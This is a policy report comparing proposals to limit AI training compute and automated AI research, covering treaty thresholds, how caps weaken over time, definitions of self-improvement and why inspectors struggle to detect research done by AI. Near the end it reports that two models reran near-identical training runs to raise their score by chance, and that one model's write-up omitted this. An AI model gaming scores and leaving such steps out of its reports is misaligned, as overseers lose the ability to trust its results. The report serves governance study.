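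The objections are connected because Pachocki's measure applies to the raw model after pretraining. Later reinforcement learning teaches the model skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems, without changing the score that counts towards the limit. A company that had reached the limit would therefore put its effort into reinforcement learning. It might also keep some kinds of text out of pretraining so that its raw model scored badly, then teach the model that material later.

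Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares publicly released reasoning models whose raw versions had the same perplexity. Newer models still did better on an index that combines many benchmarks, and their scores rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading companies, a complete freeze on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, and a year's worth of gains would take about 23 months. Ivanov is unsure that it would hold. With pretraining frozen, companies would have a strong incentive to improve the remaining stages faster than they do now.

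A limit that halved the speed of AI progress would still be far more effective than a six-week delay. But it would not directly restrict automated research, because a model within the limit could do any research it was capable of, including on better reinforcement learning. Amodei's waiting period targets the self-improvement loop better. The two would work together, since the limit would apply to the raw model and the waiting period to how soon anyone may use it to build a successor.

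### Washington and Beijing on binding limits

Companies can adopt these measures voluntarily, but each would fear falling behind the others. A law or treaty would need the American government's support. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI, according to Aguirre. A week later, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what the White House calls "Super Intelligence". The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

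The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. That would be a large change from the June executive order, which ruled out reading its testing scheme as a licensing requirement. Compulsory audits could make it easier to enforce a waiting period or a perplexity limit later. But an audit only checks whether a company follows its rules, so the government would still have to add a rule about self-improvement.

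China's government has been more supportive of international institutions but no more specific about limits. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 said AI should always remain under human control and supported UN talks on an international body to govern it. The initiative also opposed technological barriers that keep other countries from developing AI, and set no limits on training or research. Goldstein believes China's interest in safeguards is largely a way to reduce the American lead. Even if he is right, China might accept a limit that bound both countries, since the country in the lead would give up more by stopping. The two countries would find it harder to agree on American export controls, which Amodei wants to keep.

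The US and Chinese governments have agreed on one small step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The White House moved to set it up in September, which Amodei welcomes. MIRI's draft puts a similar step before any negotiation over limits. A hotline could help if a model escaped from a laboratory in either country. It would help less with automated research, because a company whose AI was improving its successors as planned would have no incident to report.

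## The compute levels compared, and how long each would hold

The calls of September 2026 do not specify a compute level. Four of the earlier plans do, and the thresholds for their outright bans on training range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Limits in FLOP/s apply to the speed of chips or of a running system, while limits in FLOP apply to the total compute used to create one model.

| Plan | Limit | Above the limit | Post-training and inference | Who may change it |
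|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* | 10^21 FLOP | Safeguards required | Post-training unclear; inference not limited | Yearly conference reviews; a future agency adjusts |
| | 10^24 FLOP | Ban | As above | As above |
| ControlAI's regulator brief | 10^25 FLOP | Training licence | Separate licence for products built on a licensed model | AI Safety Board in each country |
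| | 10^17 FLOP/s | Compute licence for the data centre | Counts all capacity, whatever its use | As above |
| MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Post-training counts; inference does not | Head of the Technical Body for 30 days, then the Executive Council |
| | 10^24 FLOP | Ban | As above | As above |
| | 10^23 FLOP of further training on an older large model | Ban | Applies to post-training only | As above |
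| | 16 H100-equivalents (about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP/s) | Chips must move to a monitored site | Counts all capacity, whatever its use | As above |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | Duty to report | Both count | Governments, later an international agency |
| | 10^26 FLOP or 10^19 FLOP/s | One exemption from strict liability no longer applies | Both count | As above |
| | 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s | Ban | Both count | As above |

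The 2023 treaty leaves unclear whether post-training counts toward its thresholds. It defines compute broadly enough to include running a model, but bases the thresholds on the compute "required to develop" one. Tolga Bilge's draft, which Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, would set an absolute ban at 2.5 × 10^25, between MIRI's and Aguirre's thresholds. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty lets the safety institutes set the number.

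### Why the bans are a thousandfold apart

Training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 20 times MIRI's cap and a fiftieth of Aguirre's. The caps differ largely because Aguirre's is meant to stop runaway superintelligence, while MIRI's is meant to stop companies before any AI can do AI research. ControlAI's threshold can fall between them because a developer who crosses it can still train the model with a licence.

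The drafters also chose different margins of safety. MIRI set its limit below the compute of models that already existed, while Aguirre's limit was above all of them and would at first have restricted developers very little. A reader of MIRI's post on its thresholds warned that governments might dismiss a limit so far below those in existing law. The reader also suspected that legislators had chosen their own numbers for political feasibility rather than from any analysis of safety.

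Drafting dates matter too, and later plans should have set lower thresholds. The 2023 treaty and MIRI's November 2025 draft both start their bans at 10^24. If the computation needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, MIRI's ban would have had to start at about 1.1 × 10^23 to be as strict as the treaty's was two years earlier, so it was about nine times as permissive.

### Which limits the Claude models of 2026 would have passed

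On 4 December 2026 Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits fast algorithmic progress and considers training compute an inadequate guide to a model's abilities. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, added that outsiders often overestimate the size of the company's training runs and that many of these models took far less than 10^26 FLOP.

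All of these models would have been below Aguirre's 10^27 cap by at least a factor of ten. They would also have met the training limit of 10^26 for his exemption, so their developer could have avoided strict liability if the models ran slowly enough. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a frontier model using the same 10^26 figure, so these models fall below both thresholds. Anthropic has asked since June for a threshold of 10^25.

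The lower limits would almost certainly have covered these Anthropic models. A model would have needed to use less than 10^25 FLOP in training to stay under ControlAI's licence threshold, and less than 10^24 to stay under MIRI's ban. Anthropic hasn't published exact figures, so some of the smaller models may have fallen below the licence threshold, but a frontier model trained on less than 10^24 FLOP would be much more surprising than what Kaplan announced.

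The result also depends on which computation one counts. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's figure includes post-training. This matters because much recent improvement has come from post-training. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet predicted text about equally well after pretraining but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of abilities. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* also counts the computation behind earlier AIs that helped to make the model. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, so a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP could have a much higher total under its rules.

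Kaplan's statement covers most of the models, but the ones it leaves out may be the strongest. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training run sizes from public clues, replied to backslashN that Mythos and Fable could well have used more than 10^26. He guesses that the run Anthropic has delayed until January will use about 1.5 × 10^27. A run that size would exceed even Aguirre's cap.

### Whether the disclosure undermines compute limits

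backslashN calls the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal is Plan A, which Larsen and Dean recommend alongside MIRI's agreement as a longer-term regime. By backslashN's account, Plan A would let developers publish better algorithms because inspectors would already be watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less computation than its drafters assumed, unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Another commenter concludes that secret projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, and that a pause therefore couldn't last as long.

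Nesov answers that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities need. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods discovered since then are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP. On the assumptions MIRI used for its chip limit, that run would occupy 10,000 H100s for about four months, or 1,000 for more than three years. A cluster of 10,000 is hard to hide. Nesov's answer is convincing for now, but it will no longer hold once the same ability takes 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s can perform in 12 days.

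Kaplan's more serious claim, according to 机器之心, is that a developer free to do research at any speed might be able to stay at the frontier without ever training a model on more than 10^26 FLOP. Such a developer would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. MIRI estimates that a run of 10^24 FLOP costs about a million dollars. At that rate, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost around $100 million, or 1% of that quarter's spending, and a cap on the size of single runs would not restrict most of the rest.

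Larsen and Dean's proposed cap on research to make AI more capable would limit part of that remainder. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, and an independent auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company starts with 64% of its computing power in such research, and cutting the share to 15% would reduce the amount by a factor of 4.3. But if the company's total computing power grew as fast as Anthropic's spending, fourfold a year, the research would be back to its original amount in about a year. A cap on the share therefore also loosens over time, because companies add chips rather than because algorithms improve.

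### How fast a fixed cap loosens

Suppose better methods divide the computation needed for a given ability by *r* each year. After *t* years, a cap *C* permits what once took

C × r^t.

The time until a run at the cap matches what a larger run of size *F* can do today is therefore

t = log(F ÷ C) ÷ log r.

Estimates of *r* vary widely. MIRI relied on a 2024 estimate of about 3 by Ho and colleagues, but noted that newer data pointed to a much faster trend. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated about 6 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and MIRI's own analysis that month suggested *r* might be as high as 60. The next table gives the years until a run at each cap could match a 10^26 run of December 2026.

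| Cap | r = 3 | r = 6 | r = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 8.4 | 5.1 | 2.2 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 6.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 4.2 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.6 |

Each tenfold cut in the cap makes it hold 2.1 years longer at the slower of Ho's rates and 1.3 years longer at the faster one. The thousandfold gap between MIRI's cap and Aguirre's therefore amounts to about six years at the slower rate or four at the faster. That is a lot if governments use the time to make AI safe, but neither cap would hold for the decades that MIRI wants to be ready for unless something also slows the research.

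By the same formula, the older caps have already weakened. The 2023 treaty is three years old, so a run at its limit of 10^24 FLOP can now do what took about 2.7 × 10^25 then if *r* is 3, or 2.2 × 10^26 if it is 6. Both are more than was used to train GPT-4, the best model of 2023, which was 20 times over the limit. If states had adopted the treaty and never revised it, developers could now legally train a better model than GPT-4. MIRI's cap is a year old, and at the slower rate a run at the cap would already match DeepSeek-V3, a model MIRI set the cap to exclude.

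### What the formula leaves out

The rate *r* depends partly on the agreement itself. MIRI's ban on research into better methods is meant to bring *r* close to 1, and at 1 a cap would hold indefinitely. Even an imperfect ban would help. If secret and accidental discoveries kept *r* at 1.5, training runs capped at 10^24 would take over 11 years to match what 10^26 achieves today. The 2023 treaty and *Keep the Future Human* don't include such a ban, so the figures in the table apply to them more directly.

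Automated research would have the opposite effect. If AI makes algorithmic progress *s* times as fast, *r* becomes r^s and each duration in the table is divided by *s*. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post, estimates that AI makes engineers 1.6 times as fast but AI progress as a whole only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast, since engineering is one part of the work and experiments also need chips. It attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of progress to algorithms. If the whole speed-up came through algorithms, they would be improving about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as they otherwise would, which at most shortens 4.2 years to 3.2. A tenfold speed-up in algorithmic progress would shorten it to five months.

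Some evidence suggests that the rate has already risen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) studied the figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. The models' average error in predicting OpenAI's code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Loss also falls when a company trains with more computation, so these figures don't measure *r*. Scores on capability tests have not sped up as much, and Radar Digital reports that researchers disagree about why. Even so, a government would be unwise to assume that *r* is still 3 because it was 3 in 2024.

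Low caps could last longer than the table suggests, because some methods save more computation in large runs than in small ones. If a new method saved 90% of the computation at 10^26 but only half at 10^24, it would improve the largest models as much as ten times the computation would, but models at MIRI's limit only as much as doubling it. An *r* measured on the largest models would then be too high for models under a cap. But small models can also learn from text that existing large ones write, which could make low caps fail sooner. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how strictly inspectors police training data.

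### Who can lower the limits, and how quickly

All of the plans that set numerical limits let someone change those limits. Between two of the 2023 treaty's yearly conferences, the cap would loosen threefold or sixfold. States could correct for that by setting each new limit low enough for the year ahead. If the cap loosened 60-fold a year, they would have to allow for almost two orders of magnitude in advance, and they would probably set the limit too high because they would be reluctant to ban models that look harmless.

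Revising the cap every couple of months, as Heim and Koessler suggest, would require much less guesswork. In two months a cap loosens by 20% if *r* is 3, by 35% if it is 6, and by only 100% if it is 60. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty's institutes could work at that pace if they agreed with one another. ControlAI gives the job to an AI Safety Board, which would be advised by a group of scientists and could order a model's shutdown. A national board could act faster than a conference of states, but each country would have its own, and a developer could move to the country with the slowest board.

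On paper, MIRI's emergency procedure is the fastest way to lower the cap. A change lasts 30 days without the Executive Council's approval, and in that time the cap would loosen by only 9% to 16% at Ho's two rates. But either the United States or China could then let the change lapse. Under Aguirre's plan, an agency would negotiate the new cap, but the chips could apply it almost immediately because they need a new licence for each block of computation. None of the other plans has a comparable way to put a lower cap into effect.

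Setting the limit also requires knowing how far algorithms have advanced, which outsiders have estimated poorly. After Anthropic's disclosure, Nesov halved an earlier estimate that a previous generation of its Opus models took about 50,000 H100s. A regulator who relied on public estimates would have overestimated the computation frontier models needed and set the cap too high. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would see the training code and would test models in the monitored range, which should give them a better estimate. The other plans would need a similar right to see companies' internal figures.

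Even a regulator with perfect information and no vetoes could not keep lowering the cap forever. Keeping a 10^24 cap equally strict would mean lowering it to 10^22 after 4.2 years at the slower rate or 2.6 at the faster one, and to 10^20 after twice as long. A single H100 at full speed performs 10^20 operations in little more than a day. A commenter on MIRI's post thinks it possible that 10^20 FLOP is already enough to train a superintelligence, and argues that an agreement has to be designed so that it never needs a limit that low, because nobody could enforce one.

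## Where each plan draws the line between permitted and forbidden research

Every compute cap becomes less effective as training methods improve, so how long it lasts depends on which research the agreement still allows. The plans define forbidden research very differently, so it helps to apply them to the same cases. Suppose a company is developing a general-purpose language model. An AI assistant fixes typos in the training code, and an older model writes training data for its successor. An agent tunes the training run, a team of agents runs many small experiments to find a better training method, and other agents do safety research.

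Only the typos have an explicit answer, in A Narrow Path. The other entries in the table are readings of the drafters' wording.

| Activity | *A Narrow Path* | MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues | Conditional AI Safety Treaty, by Scholefield and colleagues | Amodei's waiting period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing typos in training code | Permitted: "letting Github Copilot correct typos" | Permitted; during a run above 10^22 FLOP, only as a pre-approved change | Permitted, unless the new model is under a pause | Permitted with an older model; unclear with a new one |
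| Writing training data for a successor | Probably forbidden: "a major role" | Permitted with approved methods of "data generation" | As above | Forbidden with a new model for 60 to 90 days, then permitted |
| Tuning a training run | Unclear | Permitted within the training limits | As above | As above |
| Finding a better training method | Forbidden: "a major role in the research" | Forbidden if it would "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" computation; otherwise unclear | Permitted; unclear during a pause | As above |
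| Safety research | Unclear | Permitted if it does not advance "general cognitive capabilities" | Permitted; unclear during a pause | Permitted with an older model; unclear with a new one |

Most other proposals of 2026 are too vague to include. The September call by heads of government doesn't mention self-improvement, and the civil society groups that want to limit it don't define it. OpenAI's perplexity limit would permit all five activities as long as the resulting raw model stayed within the limit. IFP would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and then set thresholds for those. It would therefore have to rule on cases like these five, but a company that crossed a threshold would face incentives to move its resources elsewhere, not a ban.

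### From fixing typos to finding new methods

A small code edit can have a large effect on a model. For example, one mistyped variable name can make a training program ignore half its data without any error message, and an AI assistant that corrects it may improve the model more than a month of research would. A Narrow Path exempts such corrections because the task is minor, even if the result is a much better model. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors review the code before any run above 10^22 FLOP. After that, the developer may make only "small modifications" that the Technical Body has approved in advance, and must report each one.

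Training data is harder to classify. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* puts synthetic data, which is produced by an AI, in the same feedback loop as better training algorithms. A model that wrote most of its successor's data would surely have "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs", which A Narrow Path forbids. A model that wrote only 2% would be a less clear case, because a few thousand worked examples late in training can change a model's behaviour more than the same amount of ordinary web text. A court could look to the ban's purpose and ask whether people had been able to check the data, since ControlAI wants feedback loops between AIs to stay "slow and supervisable, understandable and manageable by humans", as quoted in *Critique of The Narrow Path*.

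MIRI's draft sets no limit on how much of the data an AI can write. The coalition could whitelist only some ways of generating data, but a company could then use an approved method to generate all of its data.

The tuning agent falls between two of ControlAI's examples. It does more than write a trivial function, because it decides how large each adjustment to the weights should be and when to change that size. But it doesn't adjust the weights itself, which is what the plan forbids a language model to do. MIRI's draft allows tuning with known methods, but the trial runs may need permission. The draft's definition of a training run includes "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", so an agent that tried 200 settings at 10^20 FLOP each would use 2 × 10^22 FLOP in total, twice the Monitored Threshold, even though each trial used only a hundredth of the threshold.

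An OpenAI employee said the company had already largely automated the training of new experimental models, with AI systems running experiments that people direct, according to Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*. A Narrow Path would probably forbid this, because the AI systems' role would be hard to call minor. Whether MIRI's draft would forbid it depends on what the experiments were for.

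The team of agents looking for a better training method is the clearest violation of A Narrow Path. It would probably violate MIRI's draft too, although each experiment could be legal on its own. Under the assumptions MIRI used for its chip limit, a cluster of 16 H100s, which the draft leaves unmonitored, could run a 10^19 FLOP experiment in about ten and a half minutes, or about 50,000 of them in a year. None would come near the amount of compute that needs approval. Only the research ban in Article VIII applies, and it covers research that "would materially advance toward ASI".

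Applying the word "would" requires predicting what the research will find. A team might search for a year and find nothing, or find a large improvement in its first week while studying something else. The draft partly addresses this by letting researchers ask its Research Controls division where the boundary lies, so a careful group could check before starting. That suits people who spend months on one idea. Agents that generate hundreds of ideas a day would need either hundreds of rulings or one ruling on the whole project before anyone knew what the ideas were.

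The conditional treaty does not forbid any of the five activities in themselves. Scholefield and colleagues propose "a compute threshold above which development requires rigorous oversight", and the auditors examine the resulting model. If the institutes found its risk unacceptable, the pause would stop all development of that model, including fixing typos in its training code. It would presumably also stop the safety training that might have made the model acceptable, unless the institutes made an exception.

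### Who does the research, what it achieves, or what the model can do

Suppose a new method makes it possible to train a model with a tenth of the usual computation. A Narrow Path allows the discovery if people made it but prohibits it if AI agents did. MIRI's draft bans the work in both cases because of what it achieves. The conditional treaty allows it in both cases, and the institutes get involved only if a developer uses the method to train a model above the compute threshold. A developer using such an efficient method might not need to exceed the threshold.

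What the research achieves matters most for safety, because a better training method makes every cap less effective, whether a person or an AI found it. The argument for restricting research by AI systems in particular is that they could make such discoveries much faster and that people may stop understanding the work. Restricting only AI systems also interferes less with ordinary science, because people could still study algorithms. But distinguishing human from AI research is useful only while people and AI systems do recognisably different work.

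In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, a paper from Meta's AI research group, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that self-improvement is dangerous and that people and AIs should do AI research together, "from ideation to experimentation". They expect this collaboration to be easier to achieve than self-improvement, to speed up AI research and to lead to a safer form of superintelligence. A Narrow Path would forbid it, even with people involved throughout, because the AI has a major role at every stage. MIRI's draft would forbid the part of the research that makes general-purpose AI significantly more capable, which is much of its purpose.

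A rule could instead depend on whether people take part. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a red line that international scientists, including Turing Award winners, suggested in 2024. An AI could improve itself or another AI only with "explicit human approval and assistance". All five activities could be legal under this rule. Requiring assistance is stricter than requiring approval, because a person can approve work without understanding it. But an engineer who only starts the agents and repairs their servers has arguably assisted them.

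*How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) is more specific about the work, describing recursive self-improvement as an AI system that "proposes, implements, evaluates and integrates changes to itself or its successor" with no human involvement. An inspector could use this as a checklist and ask who performed each of the four steps. The team of agents might do the first three and leave an engineer to add the new method to the company's code. As a legal test, however, a company could easily avoid it by automating everything except the last step and keeping one person there.

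All these definitions also depend on people being able to tell when an AI's results feed back into the AI. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* warns that a system with no such feedback at one level may have it at another, citing a language model with fixed weights that uses its memory to change its behaviour. A team of agents that kept notes on which experiments worked could get better at research without any training run. MIRI's definition of frontier training methods excludes methods that don't change the parameters, "such as prompting", so it probably wouldn't cover this kind of improvement. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* still favours a moratorium on AIs that improve themselves or train other AIs, but doesn't expect it to remove all the danger.

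### Two attempts at a general definition

The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, is trying to find a line that governments could use, and its director for AI security research has begun a series on the subject. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson considers how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

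Thinking in terms of configurations is promising because the same model can be harmless in one and dangerous in another. A coding assistant that suggests changes for an engineer to accept has much less influence than the same model with permission to start training runs, judge the results and rewrite the code for the next run. A lawyer can describe those permissions without measuring the model's intelligence. The permissions would also separate the typo-fixing assistant from the team of agents more clearly than the phrase "major role" does.

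It would be difficult to base a ban on the Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*. The paper predicts that self-improvement will emerge gradually, through improvements in models, their tools and the systems that coordinate many agents. It also reports that there is no consensus on which signals should trigger closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. If the change is gradual, no single configuration marks where it begins, and a treaty that listed forbidden configurations would need constant revision. Graded safeguards suit a gradual change better than a prohibition, so this work would fit most easily into a conditional treaty or IFP's plan.

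Agreeing on definitions could also take years. In its June critique of OpenAI's proposals, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed to a 2022 US law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years after the law passed, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, even though a single country was defining events that had already happened to its own companies. The United States and China would have to agree on how to define research that neither fully discloses.

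The five-level scale by researchers in China, which Live Science described in October, runs from development led by people to systems that direct their own development. Negotiators could choose a level and forbid anything above it. Everyone would know where the limit was, and governments could tighten the rule by choosing a lower level, without redefining anything.

One company may belong at several levels of automation at once. At Anthropic, Claude writes most of the code while people still choose the goals, so the company would look highly automated in engineering and much less so in research. A regulator who averaged the two could miss the one that mattered. A company might also keep its official level low by having people approve goals that an AI had suggested.

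The scale also measures only how independent the AI is and leaves out how much its work matters. The commercial AI that trained and improved a small language model for Conitzer without guidance would rank near the top, though the experiment endangered nobody. A team of agents that improved the world's best model under human direction would rank lower but could be far more dangerous.

The scale would therefore work better as a reporting requirement than as a ban. If every leading company reported its level for each kind of research quarterly, governments could anticipate the change. A treaty ban would also need, at least, a description of what the AI may change without review and a minimum size for the models it affects. Jackson's focus on configurations could help with the description. The minimum size would still depend on a compute threshold or a capability test, and either would have the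 same weaknesses as in the existing plans.

### Should AI-run safety research be exempt?

Any strict ban on automated research raises the question of whether to exempt AI systems' work on AI safety. OpenAI had a team, since disbanded, that aimed to automate alignment research (research on giving AI systems the right goals). This is still a key focus of Anthropic's Alignment Science team, according to Scher and colleagues. If governments need safety research before they can lift a halt, a ban that slows this research could prolong the halt and make it more likely to collapse. IFP would go further than an exemption and give companies that crossed its thresholds incentives to move resources into safety research.

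The case against exempting safety research is that it uses the same skills and tools as capabilities research. In both, agents write training code, run experiments on models and compare the results. A single discovery can also advance both. Researchers who cared about safety helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training strengthens the kind they prefer. It made models better at following people's wishes, and it also helped turn them into products that hundreds of millions of people use. If a team of agents made a similar discovery under an exemption, the company's models would become more capable as well as safer, and the company would still know how to make models more capable.

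Capabilities research also produces results that are easier for a machine to check than those of safety research. A program can measure within minutes whether a new method trains a model faster. It is much harder to score whether a model is honest or only behaves well when it appears to be under observation. Agents that learn from scores will therefore tend to make faster progress on capabilities, even if a company assigns equal numbers of agents to each kind of research. An exemption for safety research might speed it up and still leave it further behind capabilities research.

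The draft by Scher and colleagues defines its exemptions by activity rather than purpose. It exempts "safety evaluations" and other work that the head of the Technical Body considers safe. An exemption based on purpose would be nearly worthless, because a company can describe most work on training as an effort to make its models more reliable. Under the draft's other rules, agents could also apply approved safety training to existing models, using no more than 10^23 FLOP. A new safety technique would be legal to develop if it did not also significantly raise capabilities, but nobody could use it in a run above 10^22 FLOP until it was on the whitelist.

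This line roughly separates research that examines a model from research that changes one. Agents could search for hidden behaviour, try to provoke a model into deceiving people, or study its internal activity. Such work is less likely to produce a better training method, but the separation isn't perfect. For example, a good test of whether a model can do AI research is also good material for training it to do that research, so inspectors would have to keep the test away from the people and agents who train models.

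Some of the safety work on IFP's list is easier to exempt. It includes making society more resilient, which could mean having agents repair weaknesses in hospital software or improve the detection of new diseases. That research need not involve training general-purpose AI, so neither A Narrow Path's ban nor MIRI's would normally apply to it.

New ways of training powerful models to have the right goals are what supporters of automated alignment most want, and they are also the hardest work to exempt. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be able or trustworthy enough to do this research. If they are right, an exemption would give up much of the ban's protection for research that nobody can rely on. But if early systems could do it well, refusing an exemption could delay by years progress on the problem the halt is supposed to give people time to solve. Exempting the examination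 of models is defensible under either view, because people can often check a reported flaw by reproducing it. An exemption for new training methods would need much stronger evidence that people can check the agents' work, and it would permit the same search for better methods that the ban is meant to stop.

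## Detecting automated research and punishing violations

It is much easier to detect when a company breaks a treaty's cap on training than when it breaks a ban on automated research. A large training run uses thousands of connected chips, while an AI system doing research runs in much the same way as one answering customers' emails.

### Why research by AI leaves little trace

In a large training run, groups of chips each process part of the data, calculate how the model's weights should change, and pool their results before the next step. For a model with 100 billion weights, a full set of changes takes 200 gigabytes if each is a 16-bit number. If a step lasts ten seconds, each group must send at least 160 gigabits per second. Inspectors could recognise that traffic by its volume, without seeing the data or the model.

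Copies of a finished model exchange much less data than chips do during training. Each copy needs only a small set of linked chips. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second, at about four bytes per token, produces 3,200 bits per second, or one fifty-millionth of the training traffic. An inspector would have to read what the agent writes to tell whether it is working on a training method or a tax return.

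Research also needs experiments, and testing a training method involves a training run, which inspectors could look for. But many useful experiments are far too small to need approval under any of the plans. Training has also become harder to distinguish from inference, because in reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time running the model on practice tasks rather than changing its weights.

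MIRI's draft lets old models run, which avoids the harder problem of controlling inference. Scher and colleagues did not think it obvious in 2025 that running these models would bring superintelligence much closer. They accepted that governments would have to control inference too once an AI could "substantially automate AI development itself". They saw an early sign of this problem in OpenAI's o-series models, which become more capable by computing for longer before they answer.

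### How much of Anthropic's research Claude leads

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. An AI "leads" a task when it does most of the work from a general instruction and people only supervise. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how the company carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the automation from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no people). More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration with AI, and none reached level 5.

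The index measures who does the work, but not how fast or how well they do it. If Claude finished its 26% instantly and gave no help with the rest, the research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if other tasks were holding the research up. Claude also did the rating, though rating errors alone are unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. A treaty could use such an index only if outsiders chose the sample and checked the ratings.

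### How much faster the research has become

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how fast Anthropic's models are improving. METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests leading AI models. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that the models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of capabilities, they were improving 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

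METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On the simplest reading, the pace would have risen from 1 to about 1.2 without AI, rather than to 1.9. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent the rest of the work. But METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

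A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up for the researchers themselves, argues Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through better methods and through more training compute, so if compute grows no faster than before, the methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally,

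rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

Making two to three times as many discoveries with the same number of chips would therefore take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. The result depends heavily on the formula. If labour accounted for 70% of the effect instead of half, the four-to-nine range would fall to 2.7 to 4.8.

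Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly 12-fold speed-up, which fits Cotra's figure but is weak support for it. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that a staff survey about automation provided little evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". But if a factor of ten is even roughly right, 50 people could do what used to take 500, which would make it even harder to police research by tracking researchers.

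### What two models achieved without people

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a whole research project alone. It gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 and asked them to invent a post-training method. It compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

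Both models repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and Sol's write-up didn't mention this. Newer models that had probably learned about the human method during training still failed to match it. This suggests that AI has trouble both thinking of research ideas and carrying them out. But the test covered only one problem, and its two main models are no longer the newest. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported broader tests on Epoch's own work, in which none of six models met the standard for an employee.

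These results are compatible with METR's because Epoch removed people from the work, while METR studied a company where skilled people still choose the goals and catch the mistakes. A treaty has to deal with both situations, and the tests that could distinguish them are becoming less useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

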